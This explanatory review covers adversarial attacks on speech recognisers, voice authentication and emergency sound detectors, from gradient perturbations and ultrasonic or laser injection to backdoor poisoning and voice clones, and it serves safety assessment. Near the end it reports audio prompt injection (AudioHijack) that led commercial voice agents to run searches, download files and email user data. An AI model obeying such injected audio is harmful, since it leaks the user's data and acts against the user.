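# Adversarial Robustness of Speech Recognition, Voice Authentication and Emergency Sound Detection in Safety-Critical Use

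## How machines recognise speech, speakers and sounds, and how attacks change the result

Machine listening is the use of computers to extract information from sound. A speech recogniser turns speech, such as an emergency call, into text or commands. Speaker verification uses a voice sample to decide whether a speaker is who they claim to be. It is the core of voice authentication, the process of granting access by voice. Sound event detection identifies which sounds, such as a siren or breaking glass, occur in a recording and when.

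Neural networks now do most speech, speaker and sound recognition. By altering a sound slightly in the right way, an attacker can make these networks output a wrong answer of the attacker's choosing, sometimes without a human listener noticing anything odd. Sound altered or designed for this purpose is called adversarial audio, and the signal added to the original is called the perturbation. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a system keeps giving right answers against such sound.

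### From microphone to decision

A microphone turns air pressure into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage at regular intervals. Speech systems commonly take 16,000 measurements, or samples, per second. One second of sound is then a list of 16,000 numbers, written as x in the formulas below.

Most systems convert this list into a spectrogram, a grid showing how much energy the sound has at each pitch and moment. Software cuts the second of sound into short overlapping windows and uses a Fourier transform to find the strength of each frequency in each window. It then adds up the energy in bands spaced roughly as human hearing spaces pitch (the Mel scale) and takes the logarithm. Whisper, OpenAI's openly available speech recogniser, uses 25-millisecond windows that start every 10 milliseconds (*On the Transferability of Whisper-based Representations for "In-the-Wild" Cross-Task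 Downstream Speech Applications*, 2023) and 80 bands (*A comparative analysis between Conformer-Transducer, Whisper, and wav2vec2*, 2023). The second of sound becomes about 100 columns of 80 numbers each.

A neural network then passes the grid through many layers of arithmetic, using weights fixed during training. The three tasks look much alike up to this point, but they differ at the last step.

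A speech recogniser has to produce a sequence of words whose length is not known in advance. In Whisper, an encoder condenses the spectrogram into a set of features h, and a decoder writes the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) gives the probability of the next token as P(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, h, c), where c is a short prompt. Each token depends on both the sound and the text so far, so an early mistake can cause later ones. Other recognisers, trained with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), choose a character or a "blank" for every frame, then merge repeats and delete blanks, so that "a a b blank b" becomes "abb".

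A speaker verification system usually accepts or rejects a speaker by comparing a similarity score with a threshold. At enrolment, the system condenses a customer's speech into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and stores it. When someone later claims to be that customer, the system computes a new embedding from their speech and measures how similar the two are. If the similarity is 0.74 and the threshold is 0.70, the system accepts the caller. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) describes newer designs in which a language model compares the voices and answers in words.

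In sound event detection, the network gives a probability for every sound on its list in every time frame. A threshold turns each probability into yes or no. For example, the network might detect a siren from frame 20 to frame 85 and no gunshot at any point. It can also detect both sounds in the same frame. Sound event classification is simpler and gives one label to a whole clip.

### Finding the perturbation

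Let f be the whole chain from samples to answer. The attacker wants the smallest perturbation d that makes the system give a chosen output t:

minimise ‖d‖ subject to f(x + d) = t

Here ‖d‖ is the size of the perturbation, for instance its largest sample or its total energy. In this form the problem is close to hopeless, because a transcript changes in jumps. Nudging one sample usually leaves every word as it was, and the attacker learns nothing about which way to go. The probabilities underneath the transcript do change smoothly, though. So the attacker works with a loss L(x + d, t), a number that falls as the network gives more probability to t, and solves

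minimise L(x + d, t) subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε

where ε is the largest perturbation the attacker will accept. Against speaker verification the loss can be the gap between the similarity score and the threshold. Against a siren detector it can be the probability of "siren" in the frames that the attacker wants to silence.

What makes this solvable is the gradient. Training a network already requires a calculation of how much the loss would change if each weight changed a little. An attacker runs the same calculation with the weights held still and asks about each sample of the sound instead. The answer is a list g of 16,000 slopes for one second of audio. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, use the standard first-order approximation for small perturbations:

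L(x + d) ≈ L(x) + g · d

If no sample may move by more than ε, the most effective attack moves every sample by exactly ε, up or down depending on its slope. The effects of all 16,000 changes then add up, whereas in random noise of the same strength most of them cancel out. If all the slopes were equally steep, the attack would produce 16,000 units of change and the noise typically about 126, the square root of 16,000. Real slopes are uneven, so this is only a rough estimate, but it explains how thousands of changes too small to notice can together produce a different sentence.

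The approximation also holds only for small changes, as Carlini and Wagner (2018) found in *Audio Adversarial Examples* when they attacked Mozilla's implementation of DeepSpeech, a neural speech recogniser. Earlier attackers had either built new, noise-like sounds or managed only target phrases that sounded like the original. Carlini and Wagner wanted the recogniser to transcribe an existing recording as any sentence they chose. A single step along the gradient could make the transcript wrong but could not produce a chosen one, because the loss fell at first and then levelled off. They therefore took up to 5,000 small steps, recalculating the gradient each time, back through the network and the frequency analysis to the raw samples. As they found solutions, they lowered the limit on the loudness of the added sound and continued.

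The attack was tested with ten wrong target sentences for each of 100 recordings and succeeded every time, with a perturbation on average 31 decibels below the speech. It also made the model transcribe classical music as sentences and return no text for speech. Suppressing speech took less distortion than producing a chosen phrase, and is perhaps the more worrying result for an emergency service. The attack needed full access to the model and about an hour of computing per recording, and it failed when the audio was played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone.

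### Kinds of attack

Carlini and Wagner's attack was targeted, meaning it had to produce one particular output. An untargeted attack only has to make the answer wrong, so the attacker maximises the loss for the correct output y. This takes much less computation. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) needed about two minutes on one processor to ruin a transcript by the medium-sized Whisper model, and about 25 minutes to force a chosen sentence. The first token was the hardest to change, and they had to give it extra weight in the loss. Carlini and Wagner thought untargeted attacks on speech were usually uninteresting because a misspelling is no use to an attacker. That judgement suits a voice assistant better than an emergency line, where a garbled address is itself harmful.

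The distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks nearly disappears when a system has only two possible answers. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) counts every attack on speaker verification as targeted. An assessor still has to specify which answer the attacker wants, because letting an impostor in and locking a customer out have different consequences.

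Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the model's internals, especially its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs. Kamel and colleagues use "black-box" more narrowly, for attackers who see only accept or reject, and call access to scores "grey-box".

One black-box method is to query the system repeatedly. *SirenAttack* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2019) used particle swarm optimisation, which tries a population of candidate perturbations and uses the returned confidence scores to move the population towards the best ones, without needing gradients. The work also extended adversarial audio beyond transcription to spoken commands, speaker recognition, sound events and music genres. Across three sound event models and three collections of recordings, between 80% and 93% of attempts produced the attacker's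 chosen label, such as "dog bark" for a gunshot. The sound event models labelled whole clips, and the speaker task was to pick one of ten known voices, so these results do not directly measure the vulnerability of frame-by-frame detectors or speaker verification.

The other method is transfer, in which the attacker builds a perturbation on a model they have and hopes that it works on the target. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2021) reported in *SoK* that attacks on speech and speaker recognition "almost universally fail to transfer". Similarly, in *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), four attack methods built on CTC models left the small Whisper model's error rate within about 1.5 percentage points of normal. But when Nafez and colleagues built perturbations on public models and played them to private versions further trained on other data, the average word error rate rose from 16.4% to 92.6%.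 *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) also reports transfer from Whisper to CTC models, using an attack that resynthesises the speech. The 2021 finding therefore no longer holds as a general rule, and keeping a model secret gives it little protection if it was developed from a public one.

Most of these attacks fit a perturbation to one recording, which the attacker must have in advance. A universal attack uses the same perturbation for many recordings, so it can in principle work on speech that nobody has uttered yet. Olivier and Raj fitted one 30-second perturbation on 70 sentences so that Whisper would misidentify their language as Serbian. On new sentences, it raised the word error rate by 20 to 40 percentage points. Universal attacks are usually weaker than attacks fitted to a single recording.

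### How large is the perturbation?

Papers usually give the size as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the original sound with the perturbation in decibels:

SNR = 20 log₁₀(‖x‖ / ‖d‖) = 10 log₁₀(power of x / power of d)

Here ‖x‖ and ‖d‖ are root-sum-of-squares sizes. A higher figure means a fainter perturbation. At 20 dB the logarithm is 1, so the perturbation has a tenth of the signal's amplitude, and at 40 dB it has a hundredth. At 14 dB the logarithm is 0.7, and 10 to the power 0.7 is about 5, so the perturbation has about a fifth of the signal's amplitude.

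Distortion percentages depend on whether they measure power or amplitude. Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so a perturbation can be a much smaller share of the speech's power than of its amplitude. Du and colleagues describe an average of 18.72 dB as under 2% distortion, which is correct for power, but in amplitude it is nearly 12%. Another common mistake is to treat every decibel figure as an SNR. Carlini and Wagner's 31 dB is the difference between the loudest sample of the speech and the loudest sample of the perturbation, so it is not comparable with an SNR from another paper.

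Even a correct SNR is a poor guide to what people notice, because it totals the energy over the whole clip regardless of when it occurs or at what frequencies. A loud sound hides fainter ones at nearby frequencies, an effect known as masking, so the same hiss can vanish under a vowel and stand out in a pause with the SNR unchanged. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, used masking to hide perturbations under the speech without requiring them to be quiet. Asked whether single clips contained any noise, listeners reported it in 19% of untouched clips, 23% of the masked attacks and 66% of attacks made by Carlini and Wagner's method. When listeners could compare a masked attack with the original, they picked the original as more natural 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

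Masking does not always hide attacks so well, so any claim that an attack is imperceptible needs its own listening test. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), 25 listeners called 82% of the originals clean, compared with 36% of the masked attacks and 14% of the unmasked ones.

Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, compared SNR with similarity judgements from 200 volunteers. The rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.18 when volunteers rated similarity and 0.26 when they chose the closer of two versions. The study used music, and its alterations included changes of pitch and speed, which sharply lower the SNR but leave a tune easy to recognise. SNR probably matches perception better for plain added noise, but speech attacks have also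 moved beyond adding noise. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* generates the speech anew, so subtracting the original does not leave a separate noise to measure. It relies instead on speech-quality scores and on human transcribers, who got 5.47% of the words wrong.

### Counting errors

The standard measure for speech recognisers is the word error rate, which is the number of words the transcript replaces (S), drops (D) or inserts (I), divided by the number of words spoken (N), or (S + D + I) / N. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) gives an example with the ten words "roaming endlessly around the park she wants to go home". With random noise added, the large Whisper model transcribed "roaming" as "blooming", an error rate of 10%. Under attack, it produced a longer text about olympics and a free world, and the rate passed 200%. The rate can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors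 but do not increase N.

Speaker verification needs separate rates for separate mistakes. The figures in this table are invented for illustration.

| Rate | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False non-match rate | 1,000 genuine comparisons, 20 rejected | 2% |
| False match rate | 10,000 impostor comparisons, 10 accepted | 0.1% |
| Spoof acceptance rate | 200 attempts with voice clones, 60 accepted | 30% |
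| Attack success rate | 50 adversarial recordings, 45 give the output the attacker wanted | 90% |

Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate. The equal error rate is the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal. It is a convenient single number for comparing systems, though few operators would choose to run at that threshold.

All four results in the table could come from one system. An ordinary false match test uses other people speaking in their own voices as impostors, so its 0.1% puts no limit on the 30% below it. Attack success rates also need care, because papers define success differently. Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only if the transcript matched the attacker's chosen phrase letter for letter. Lan and colleagues count an untargeted attack on speaker identification as successful if the system names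 any speaker other than the right one.

### Noise is a different test

Speech recognisers have become very good in noisy places, and it is tempting to take this as a sign of general toughness. Olivier and Raj tested the idea on Whisper, whose resistance to noise was a large part of its appeal, and on a model of similar architecture from the SpeechBrain toolkit that had learned from far less speech. These are their word error rates:

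| Model | Clean speech | White noise at 0 dB | Attack at 40 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% |
| Whisper small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% |
| Whisper large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% |

The small Whisper model, the closest match to SpeechBrain in size, did far better than SpeechBrain in noise, but the two performed about equally under attack. The large Whisper model did better in both conditions, so size seems to help. But for the large model, a perturbation at a hundredth of the speech's amplitude did slightly more damage than white noise as strong as the speech.

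A gap of 40 dB is close to the rough gradient estimate for one second of sound, which is a factor of 126 in amplitude, or 42 dB. The match is partly luck, because the test recordings were longer and real networks are more complex than the estimate assumes, but the underlying explanation holds. A noise test samples random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, and almost none of them lie near the direction in which the network is weakest. Training on varied recordings makes a network ignore directions that occur by chance, but it may barely reduce the network's sensitivity to the weakest direction, which is the one an attacker calculates.

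Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024), in *Speech Robust Bench*, found much the same across many more models. Whisper's large version handled accents, echoes, background noise and other everyday conditions best on average, but attacks fitted to each recording raised its word error rate by 53.6 points. A large model from the wav2vec 2.0 family handled everyday conditions much worse, yet such attacks raised its word error rate by only 31.1 points. Models that were more accurate on clean speech tended to resist attacks better, but the correlation was weak.

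In a safety case, failures caused by noise and failures caused by attacks also need different calculations. An engineer can estimate the number of failures from noise by recording it at a junction or in a control room, measuring how often the system fails in it, and multiplying that rate by the hours of use. Attacks have no natural frequency to measure, because the attacker chooses the moment and the recording, and can repeat whatever worked.

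## Identifying the dangerous failures, the attackers and their routes

An assessment should start from the damage that a wrong output can do, because the same output can be harmless in one product and deadly in another. If a detector falsely reports a siren and the car only lights up a dashboard symbol, the driver can ignore it. If the car pulls over on its own, the car behind may hit it. *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio* (Torp, Niyigaba and Breuer, 2026), a study of attacks on sound classifiers, sorts attackers' aims by the system's response, which an attacker wants either to prevent (bypass) or to cause (trigger).

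The assessor therefore writes down what people and machines do with each output and identifies which wrong outputs would make them do something dangerous. The table below does this for typical uses. The times are rough and depend on the installation.

| Application | Harmful output | Who suffers | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing emergency calls | Address or symptom changed or deleted | Caller or patient | Minutes |
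| | Words inserted, such as "he has a gun" | People at the address, and callers who wait while crews are away | Minutes |
| Voice commands to a vehicle or machine | Command inserted | Occupants and bystanders | Seconds |
| | Command deleted or changed, such as an ignored "stop" | Occupants and bystanders | Seconds |
| Voice authentication | Impostor accepted | Account holder, then the bank | Minutes for the theft, days until anyone notices |
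| | Rightful user locked out | Customer, above all one who urgently needs money, records or a door opened | At once |
| Siren detection in a vehicle | Missed siren | Ambulance crew, patient, other road users | Seconds for a collision, minutes for a delay |
| | Invented siren | Occupants and following traffic | Seconds |
| Gunshot and alarm detection | Missed shot or alarm | People at the scene | Seconds to minutes |
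| | Invented shot or alarm | People who meet armed police, and people elsewhere who need them | Minutes |
| Navigation by sound | Obstacle or sound source missed, invented or misplaced | People in the path | Seconds or less |

The last column shows who can still correct the mistake. A dispatcher can call back while the ambulance is setting off, but nobody can intervene before a vehicle brakes for a false siren. A later step turns these harms into numerical limits.

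Some harms lead to others. Kamel and colleagues point out that when voice authentication rejects customers, the bank usually falls back on PINs, security questions or an agent. A thief with a stolen PIN may then not need to defeat the voice check, because failing it lets him use the PIN instead. Similarly, repeated false gunshot alarms can lead staff to ignore the detector when a real shot is fired.

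### Describing the attacker

What an attacker can do depends on their access and knowledge, how many attempts they get and how stealthy they need to be. These profiles are examples to adapt to a particular site.

| Attacker | Access | Knowledge | Attempts | Need for stealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoax caller | Own telephone | Little or none | Few, each on record | Low until someone reviews the call |
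| Fraudster | Telephone or banking app, recordings of the victim | Usually only accept or reject | Few per customer, but many customers | Must satisfy any spoofing detector or agent |
| Person near a vehicle or alarm | Loudspeaker within range | Can buy the same product and take it apart | Unlimited at home, perhaps one at the scene | Often low |
| Publisher of online audio | Whatever devices play the file | Public models | One file reaches many devices | High if people are listening |
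| Insider or data supplier | Training or enrolment data | Up to complete | One may be enough | Must get past data checks |

An attacker's knowledge is harder to judge than their access, because someone who has never seen the target may have the public model it was built from. Torp and colleagues studied this case for sounds other than speech. Many sound systems reuse one of a few public CLAP (Contrastive Language–Audio Pretraining) models, which are trained to match sounds with written descriptions. The team built attacks on four of these models and then tried them on five other systems that they had never queried. The developers of one target, Pengi, had trained its CLAP-derived part further, but the best attack still overturned 86% of Pengi's correct answers on a standard collection of everyday sounds. An assessor should find out which public models a product is built from and treat anyone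 who can download them as partly informed.

The number of attempts should also be split into practice attempts and attempts on the real target. Someone who buys the same model of alarm can practise on it for months and then needs only one success at the scene. Every attempt on a bank's server passes through the bank, which can count and limit them. Kamel and colleagues rank attacks by complexity from level 0, the replay of an unaltered recording, to level 4, in which the attacker uses the system's responses to improve the next attempt. A limit on attempts mostly hampers level 4 attacks and does little against a good recording that works the first time.

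An attack needs to be stealthy only if people can hear it. An attacker can play any noise to a gunshot detector on a lamp post at three in the morning, when nobody is around. Even when people are nearby, an attacker who generates the sound from scratch doesn't have to keep it close to an original recording. Torp and colleagues' ConceptAttack takes this approach. It produces new gunshots with a sound generator trained on gunshots, and uses the gradients of the CLAP models to steer each one towards, say, "hammer". It keeps a candidate only if at least one of two unrelated sound models recognises it as a gunshot with at least 90% confidence. A bystander should therefore hear a gunshot, though this was checked with models rather than listeners.

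A test plan limited to perturbations below a certain size leaves out such generated sounds and, for an unattended detector, every loud attack.

### Files, telephone lines and loudspeakers

Digital injection requires control of a file or stream, such as an upload, a banking app or a compromised link between microphone and server. The attacker then chooses every sample that arrives, so results from purely digital experiments carry over to real attacks with little loss. Compression and resampling are the main obstacles. Kamel and colleagues note that this route scales easily but exposes the attacker to file forensics, connection authentication and traffic monitoring.

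Some assistants are built on audio-language models, which take in sound and answer in words. An attacker who controls only the audio can make these models follow the attacker's instructions. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) presents AudioHijack, an attack that does this in conversations the attacker has not seen. It shapes the perturbation to sound like natural reverberation.

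An attacker who calls by telephone controls only their own end of the line. Abdullah and colleagues list the telephone network as a separate route from direct digital input and sound played over the air. A traditional line carries 8,000 samples per second, so it loses everything above 4,000 Hz, and the network compresses the rest. Losing the higher frequencies does not necessarily stop an attack. After Torp and colleagues converted their generated sounds to 8,000 samples per second and back, one of the CLAP models used to build the sounds still gave about 74% of them the attacker's intended label. The test used everyday sounds rather than speech, and it left out telephone compression and lost packets.

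Time also limits attacks over the telephone. Kamel and colleagues consider it an open question whether anyone can compute a perturbation fast enough during a live call. An attacker can avoid this problem by preparing the whole recording in advance, but it won't include an answer to an unexpected question.

An over-the-air attack needs a loudspeaker within range of the microphone, and that loudspeaker may belong to the victim. The University of Texas at San Antonio (UTSA) describes a demonstration in which a video or audio file carried near-ultrasonic commands, so anyone who played the file on a laptop or phone also played the commands. Range depends on volume, direction and competing sounds. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) tested spoken instructions that overlapped with a user's speech to an AI agent. The instructions could work across the distances tested, but they were generally less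 effective as distance increased.

A universal perturbation can disrupt speech that the attacker has not heard in advance, but the attacker still does not know when the victim will speak. In *AudiDoS*, Gong, Ramos and colleagues (2019) therefore played one perturbation continuously. They designed it to activate as many of the network's artificial neurons as possible, to obscure the pattern that normally distinguishes "left" from "right". While optimizing it, they shifted it randomly in time so that it would not depend on alignment with a word. In a real-world test on spoken keywords, the model's error rate reached 78%. Random noise of the same size, which requires no optimization, produced an error rate of 48%.

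### What a room does to a perturbation

Clap once in a room, and a microphone on the far side records the clap followed by its echoes from walls, floor and furniture. An idealised version of this recording, for a click one sample long, is the room impulse response, h. Any longer sound is a series of samples, each of which sets off its own scaled copy of h. The microphone picks up the sum:

y[n] = h[0]x[n] + h[1]x[n − 1] + h[2]x[n − 2] + …

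This operation is a convolution, written y = h ∗ x. The loudspeaker and microphone also colour the sound, and as long as they do not distort it, h can include their effect. With background noise v, the system receives

y = h ∗ (x + d) + v = h ∗ x + h ∗ d + v

The attacker computed the perturbation d, but the network receives h ∗ d. Recognisers have learned to cope well with the same distortion in speech. *ClearMask* (2025) notes that developers add simulated reverberation to training speech, which improves recognition at a distance. The perturbation has no comparable protection, and it works only because each of its samples goes up or down to suit the slope at that instant.

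A single echo that travels 3.4 metres further than the direct sound arrives about 10 milliseconds late, which is 160 samples at the usual 16 kHz sampling rate. If the echo is half as strong as the direct sound, each sample of the attacker's perturbation arrives mixed with a half-strength copy of an earlier sample, which pushes the wrong way about half the time. A real room has thousands of echoes, and their timing depends on position. Sound travels only about 2 centimetres per sample, so moving the microphone by the width of a hand can shift an echo by several samples.

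Noise disrupts the attack by moving the whole sound to a point where the network's gradients are different, even though the perturbation is still present. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), a paper on speaker verification, names noise, reverberation and the weakening of sound with distance as the reasons small perturbations fail when played aloud.

Attackers respond by optimising for many rooms at once. With impulse responses h₁, h₂ and so on, they solve

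minimise Σᵣ L(hᵣ ∗ (x + d), t) subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε

At each step they add up the slopes from all the rooms. Changes that help in one room but hurt in another cancel out, leaving those that help in most rooms. If the simulated rooms are varied enough, the result may also work in a room the attacker has never measured. Each step requires running the network once per room.

In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, Protopopov (2026) simulated more than 700 rooms, varying the positions of the walls, loudspeaker and microphone and including a block to represent a sofa. The simulation also filtered the sound to match the limited frequency range of cheap loudspeakers and microphones, and shifted it randomly in time because the recogniser might cut the played sound into windows at different points. Some versions penalised sound that the speech would not mask.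 Protopopov then played each attack ten times through a portable loudspeaker to a laptop and counted how often the recogniser returned exactly the chosen phrase.

| Preparation | Without masking penalty | With masking penalty |
|---|---|---|
| All steps | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| No loudspeaker and microphone filter | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| No room simulation | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| No time shifts | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

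Ten playbacks are too few to conclude much from the difference between four successes and two. The word error rate, measured against the attacker's phrase, shows a clearer difference. With the masking penalty, it was 9% after full preparation and 87% without room simulation.

Protopopov expected the penalty to weaken the attack, but the attack became stronger. Part of the gain may come from the longer search, which took 11.5 hours instead of one. Listeners could still hear the attack as noise.

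*Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) used a public collection of measured impulse responses instead of simulated rooms, and also mixed in other people's speech and white noise at each step. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* uses a neural network rather than a formula to imitate playback and re-recording. An attacker who can get into the room beforehand may do better. *ClearMask* describes earlier attacks whose designers estimated the target room's acoustic response and adjusted the sound to it.

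### Measured losses between digital and played attacks

No single factor converts an attack's success rate on digital files into its success rate when played aloud. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded every time as a file but failed when played through a loudspeaker. Protopopov's procedure increased the masking penalty only after the phrase was transcribed correctly in every simulated room, yet at most four in ten playbacks succeeded in a real room.

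Torp and colleagues played their attacks through a small studio loudspeaker on a noisy street in Hollywood and inside a car, and recorded them on an iPhone. The target least like the four public models was Audio Flamingo 2, an audio-language model that shares no weights with them. On this model, 18% to 19% of the recorded generated sounds produced the attacker's chosen label, compared with 1% to 12% of the small perturbations. Before playback, the generated sounds had succeeded 8% of the time on one collection of recordings and 31% on the other, so playback raised one rate and lowered the other. Audio Flamingo 2 was right on only 40% to 49% of clean digital recordings. One collection has only ten labels, so some of the hits there were probably luck.

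An attack that only had to spoil the transcript worked much better. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* tested this by playing 100 sentences to phones facing a loudspeaker indoors. The word error rate was 7% for ordinary speech and 78% for the attacks. The distance, volume and room were favourable throughout, but the result is still serious for an emergency line.

ConceptAttack and the attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* probably survive over-the-air playback so well because neither depends on a tiny, exact waveform. Kamel and colleagues similarly explain that voice clones are robust because they carry the speaker's characteristic resonances, which a room does not destroy. They also argue that for gradient-based attacks, surviving playback and transferring to other models are competing goals. ConceptAttack also uses gradients, but it beat the small perturbations at both against Audio Flamingo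 2, so the conflict may come from requiring the perturbation to be small.

### Ultrasound, light and radio waves

A microphone can also produce a signal when there is nothing to hear. The best-known method uses ultrasound and a flaw in the microphone's amplifier. An ideal amplifier multiplies its input s by a constant. A real one adds a small squared term, giving a₁s + a₂s². The attacker takes a spoken command m(t) and uses it to vary the strength of an ultrasonic tone:

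s(t) = (1 + m(t)) cos ωt

Squaring this gives

s² = ½(1 + m)²(1 + cos 2ωt) = ½ + m + ½m² + ultrasonic terms

The microphone's filters remove the ultrasonic terms. The remaining signal includes a₂m(t), the spoken command, with some distortion from m². The command is now an ordinary speech signal inside the device, although nobody in the room heard it. *MetaGuardian* (2025) puts the usual attack frequencies between 16 and 40 kHz.

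*Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares how practical such attacks are. An attacker using ultrasound doesn't need to know the particular microphone, because the flaw is so common, and most of the equipment costs less than $1,000. The longest range was about 20 metres. Portable equipment has a shorter range, and turning up the power can make the attack audible. The review also covers sound that disturbs motion sensors, which is more of a problem for drones than for microphones.

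Attackers can also send ultrasound through solid objects. *SUAD* (2025) considers a device hidden under a table that sends ultrasound through the tabletop to a phone lying on it. This works where a cover blocks airborne sound, but the attacker has to plant the device. If the phone checks the speaker's voice, the attacker also needs samples of the owner's speech.

Laser attacks work because light of varying strength heats parts of a microphone and moves its membrane. The attacker needs a clear line of sight, a steady aim and equipment that Xiao and colleagues price at $1,000 to $5,000. They give a maximum range of 25 metres, whereas *MetaGuardian* gives more than 100 metres. The longer figure is the safer assumption for a microphone that faces a public street. Over such distances the laser usually needs a tripod, which makes moving targets hard to hit.

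Radio waves can enter through the wiring, which acts as an aerial. The range is usually short, and the attacker must first find the frequencies the circuit responds to. Xiao and colleagues warn that researchers tend to choose conditions that favour their attacks, so published ranges may not be achievable without similar preparation.

Hardening the recogniser against perturbations does little against any of these routes, because the recogniser receives a clear command and transcribes it correctly. The fault lies in assuming that a person within earshot must have spoken it.

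### Tampering with training and enrolment data

An attacker may also change what a system learns by slipping altered examples into its training set, which is called data poisoning. The purpose is usually to create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger. If a few hundred siren recordings contain a certain faint tone and are labeled "traffic", the detector may learn to classify sounds with that tone as traffic. It will still do well on ordinary test recordings, because none of them contains the tone.

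Wrong labels are easy to spot once someone listens to the recordings, so cleverer attackers leave the labels alone. In one method that Kamel and colleagues describe, the attacker starts from a correctly labelled recording x_b and looks for a version x that solves

minimise ‖g(x) − g(x_t)‖² + λ‖x − x_b‖²

Here g gives the features the network extracts, and x_t is the sound the attacker wants the finished model to get wrong. The first term makes the features of x similar to those of x_t, while the second keeps x close to the innocent recording. Training on x then leads the network to associate those features with the innocent label.

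A backdoor trigger can be almost any feature of the audio, audible or not. The survey *Backdoor Attacks against Voice Recognition Systems* (2024) cites work on triggers that use ultrasound, raised pitch or changes in audio style. *ClearMask* mentions TrojanRoom, a backdoor triggered by a room's impulse response, so the model fails because of where somebody is speaking and the attacker doesn't need to add any sound.

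To poison a model, an attacker needs an insider, a compromised supplier or a developer who trains on data collected from the open internet. The poisoned data also has to suit the model, and Kamel and colleagues report that data made to poison one speaker verification design often fails on another. The risk is therefore greatest for developers who do not know where their recordings or their starting model came from.

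Enrolment data are a smaller and probably easier target. Someone who talks a call-centre agent into re-enrolling a customer can store his own voice under that customer's name. The system then accepts him because his voice matches the stored one, so measurements of the false match rate will not reveal the attack. An assessor should examine the enrolment procedure as closely as the model.

### Would a real attacker bother?

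Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that people who attack machine learning systems in practice use simple tactics. Their argument is especially strong for sound, since anyone can play a recorded siren at a car. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019) observes that voice interfaces often obey any nearby device that plays audio, and that this has happened by accident as well as in demonstrations. A fraudster can clone a voice from a few seconds of speech without knowing anything about the bank's system. Kamel and colleagues rate adversarial perturbations against voice authentication as low in feasibility and very low in physical robustness, and voice clones as high in feasibility and moderate in physical robustness.

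Very few attacks have been documented outside the laboratory. In 2018, 9to5Google reported that the Berkeley researchers who had hidden commands in speech and music knew of no real-world use of the technique. Since then, nobody seems to have published a confirmed case of a criminal or saboteur using a computed perturbation against a working speech recogniser, voice authentication system or siren detector.

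In the well-known voice frauds, the fake voice deceived people, so these cases show that criminals use voice clones but not that anyone beat speaker verification. Kamel and colleagues nevertheless cite three of them as evidence that weaknesses in voice authentication are no longer theoretical: the theft of €220,000 from a British energy company in 2019, about $35 million from a bank in the United Arab Emirates in 2020 and $25 million from the engineering firm Arup in 2024, where the fake voice came with fake video.

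Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, looked at supposedly real-world attacks on machine learning of all kinds and selected eight for study. Several turned out to be academic demonstrations or flaws that researchers had reported to the manufacturer. The three also put the objection into figures. Let A be a model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. Suppose that every attack defeats the ordinary model, that the robust model handles attacks as well as any other input, and that all errors cost the same. Robustness then pays only if

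z < pA

If the model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, making it robust is worthwhile only if doing so lowers accuracy by no more than 0.95 percentage points. Few companies are attacked nearly that often, and robust training is also expensive.

The weak point for safety-critical use is the assumption of equal costs, and Raff and colleagues themselves say that costs can differ by orders of magnitude. If an error under attack costs k times as much as an ordinary one, their equation gives

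z < kpA / (1 − p + kp)

If one input in 10,000 is an attack and errors do equal harm with or without an attack, the acceptable loss is about 0.01 percentage points. If an error under attack does 1,000 times as much harm, the acceptable loss rises to 8.6 points. It therefore depends as much on the table of harms as on the frequency of attacks, which nobody knows well.

Raff and colleagues also make an exception for products that an attacker can take apart, such as an antivirus program sold to home users. An attacker could study its detector on any home computer, then add the text that the program trusted to malware. Car parts, alarms and smart speakers are just as easy to buy. Shared public models also weaken the objection for services that stay on a company's servers. CyberInsider's *AI assistants can be hijacked and manipulated by inaudible sounds* reports that AudioHijack recordings built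 on open models also worked on commercial voice agents from Microsoft Azure and Mistral AI. In several cases the agents ran sensitive web searches, downloaded files or emailed user data. Researchers rather than criminals carried out these attacks, but they did not need access to the commercial products' internals.

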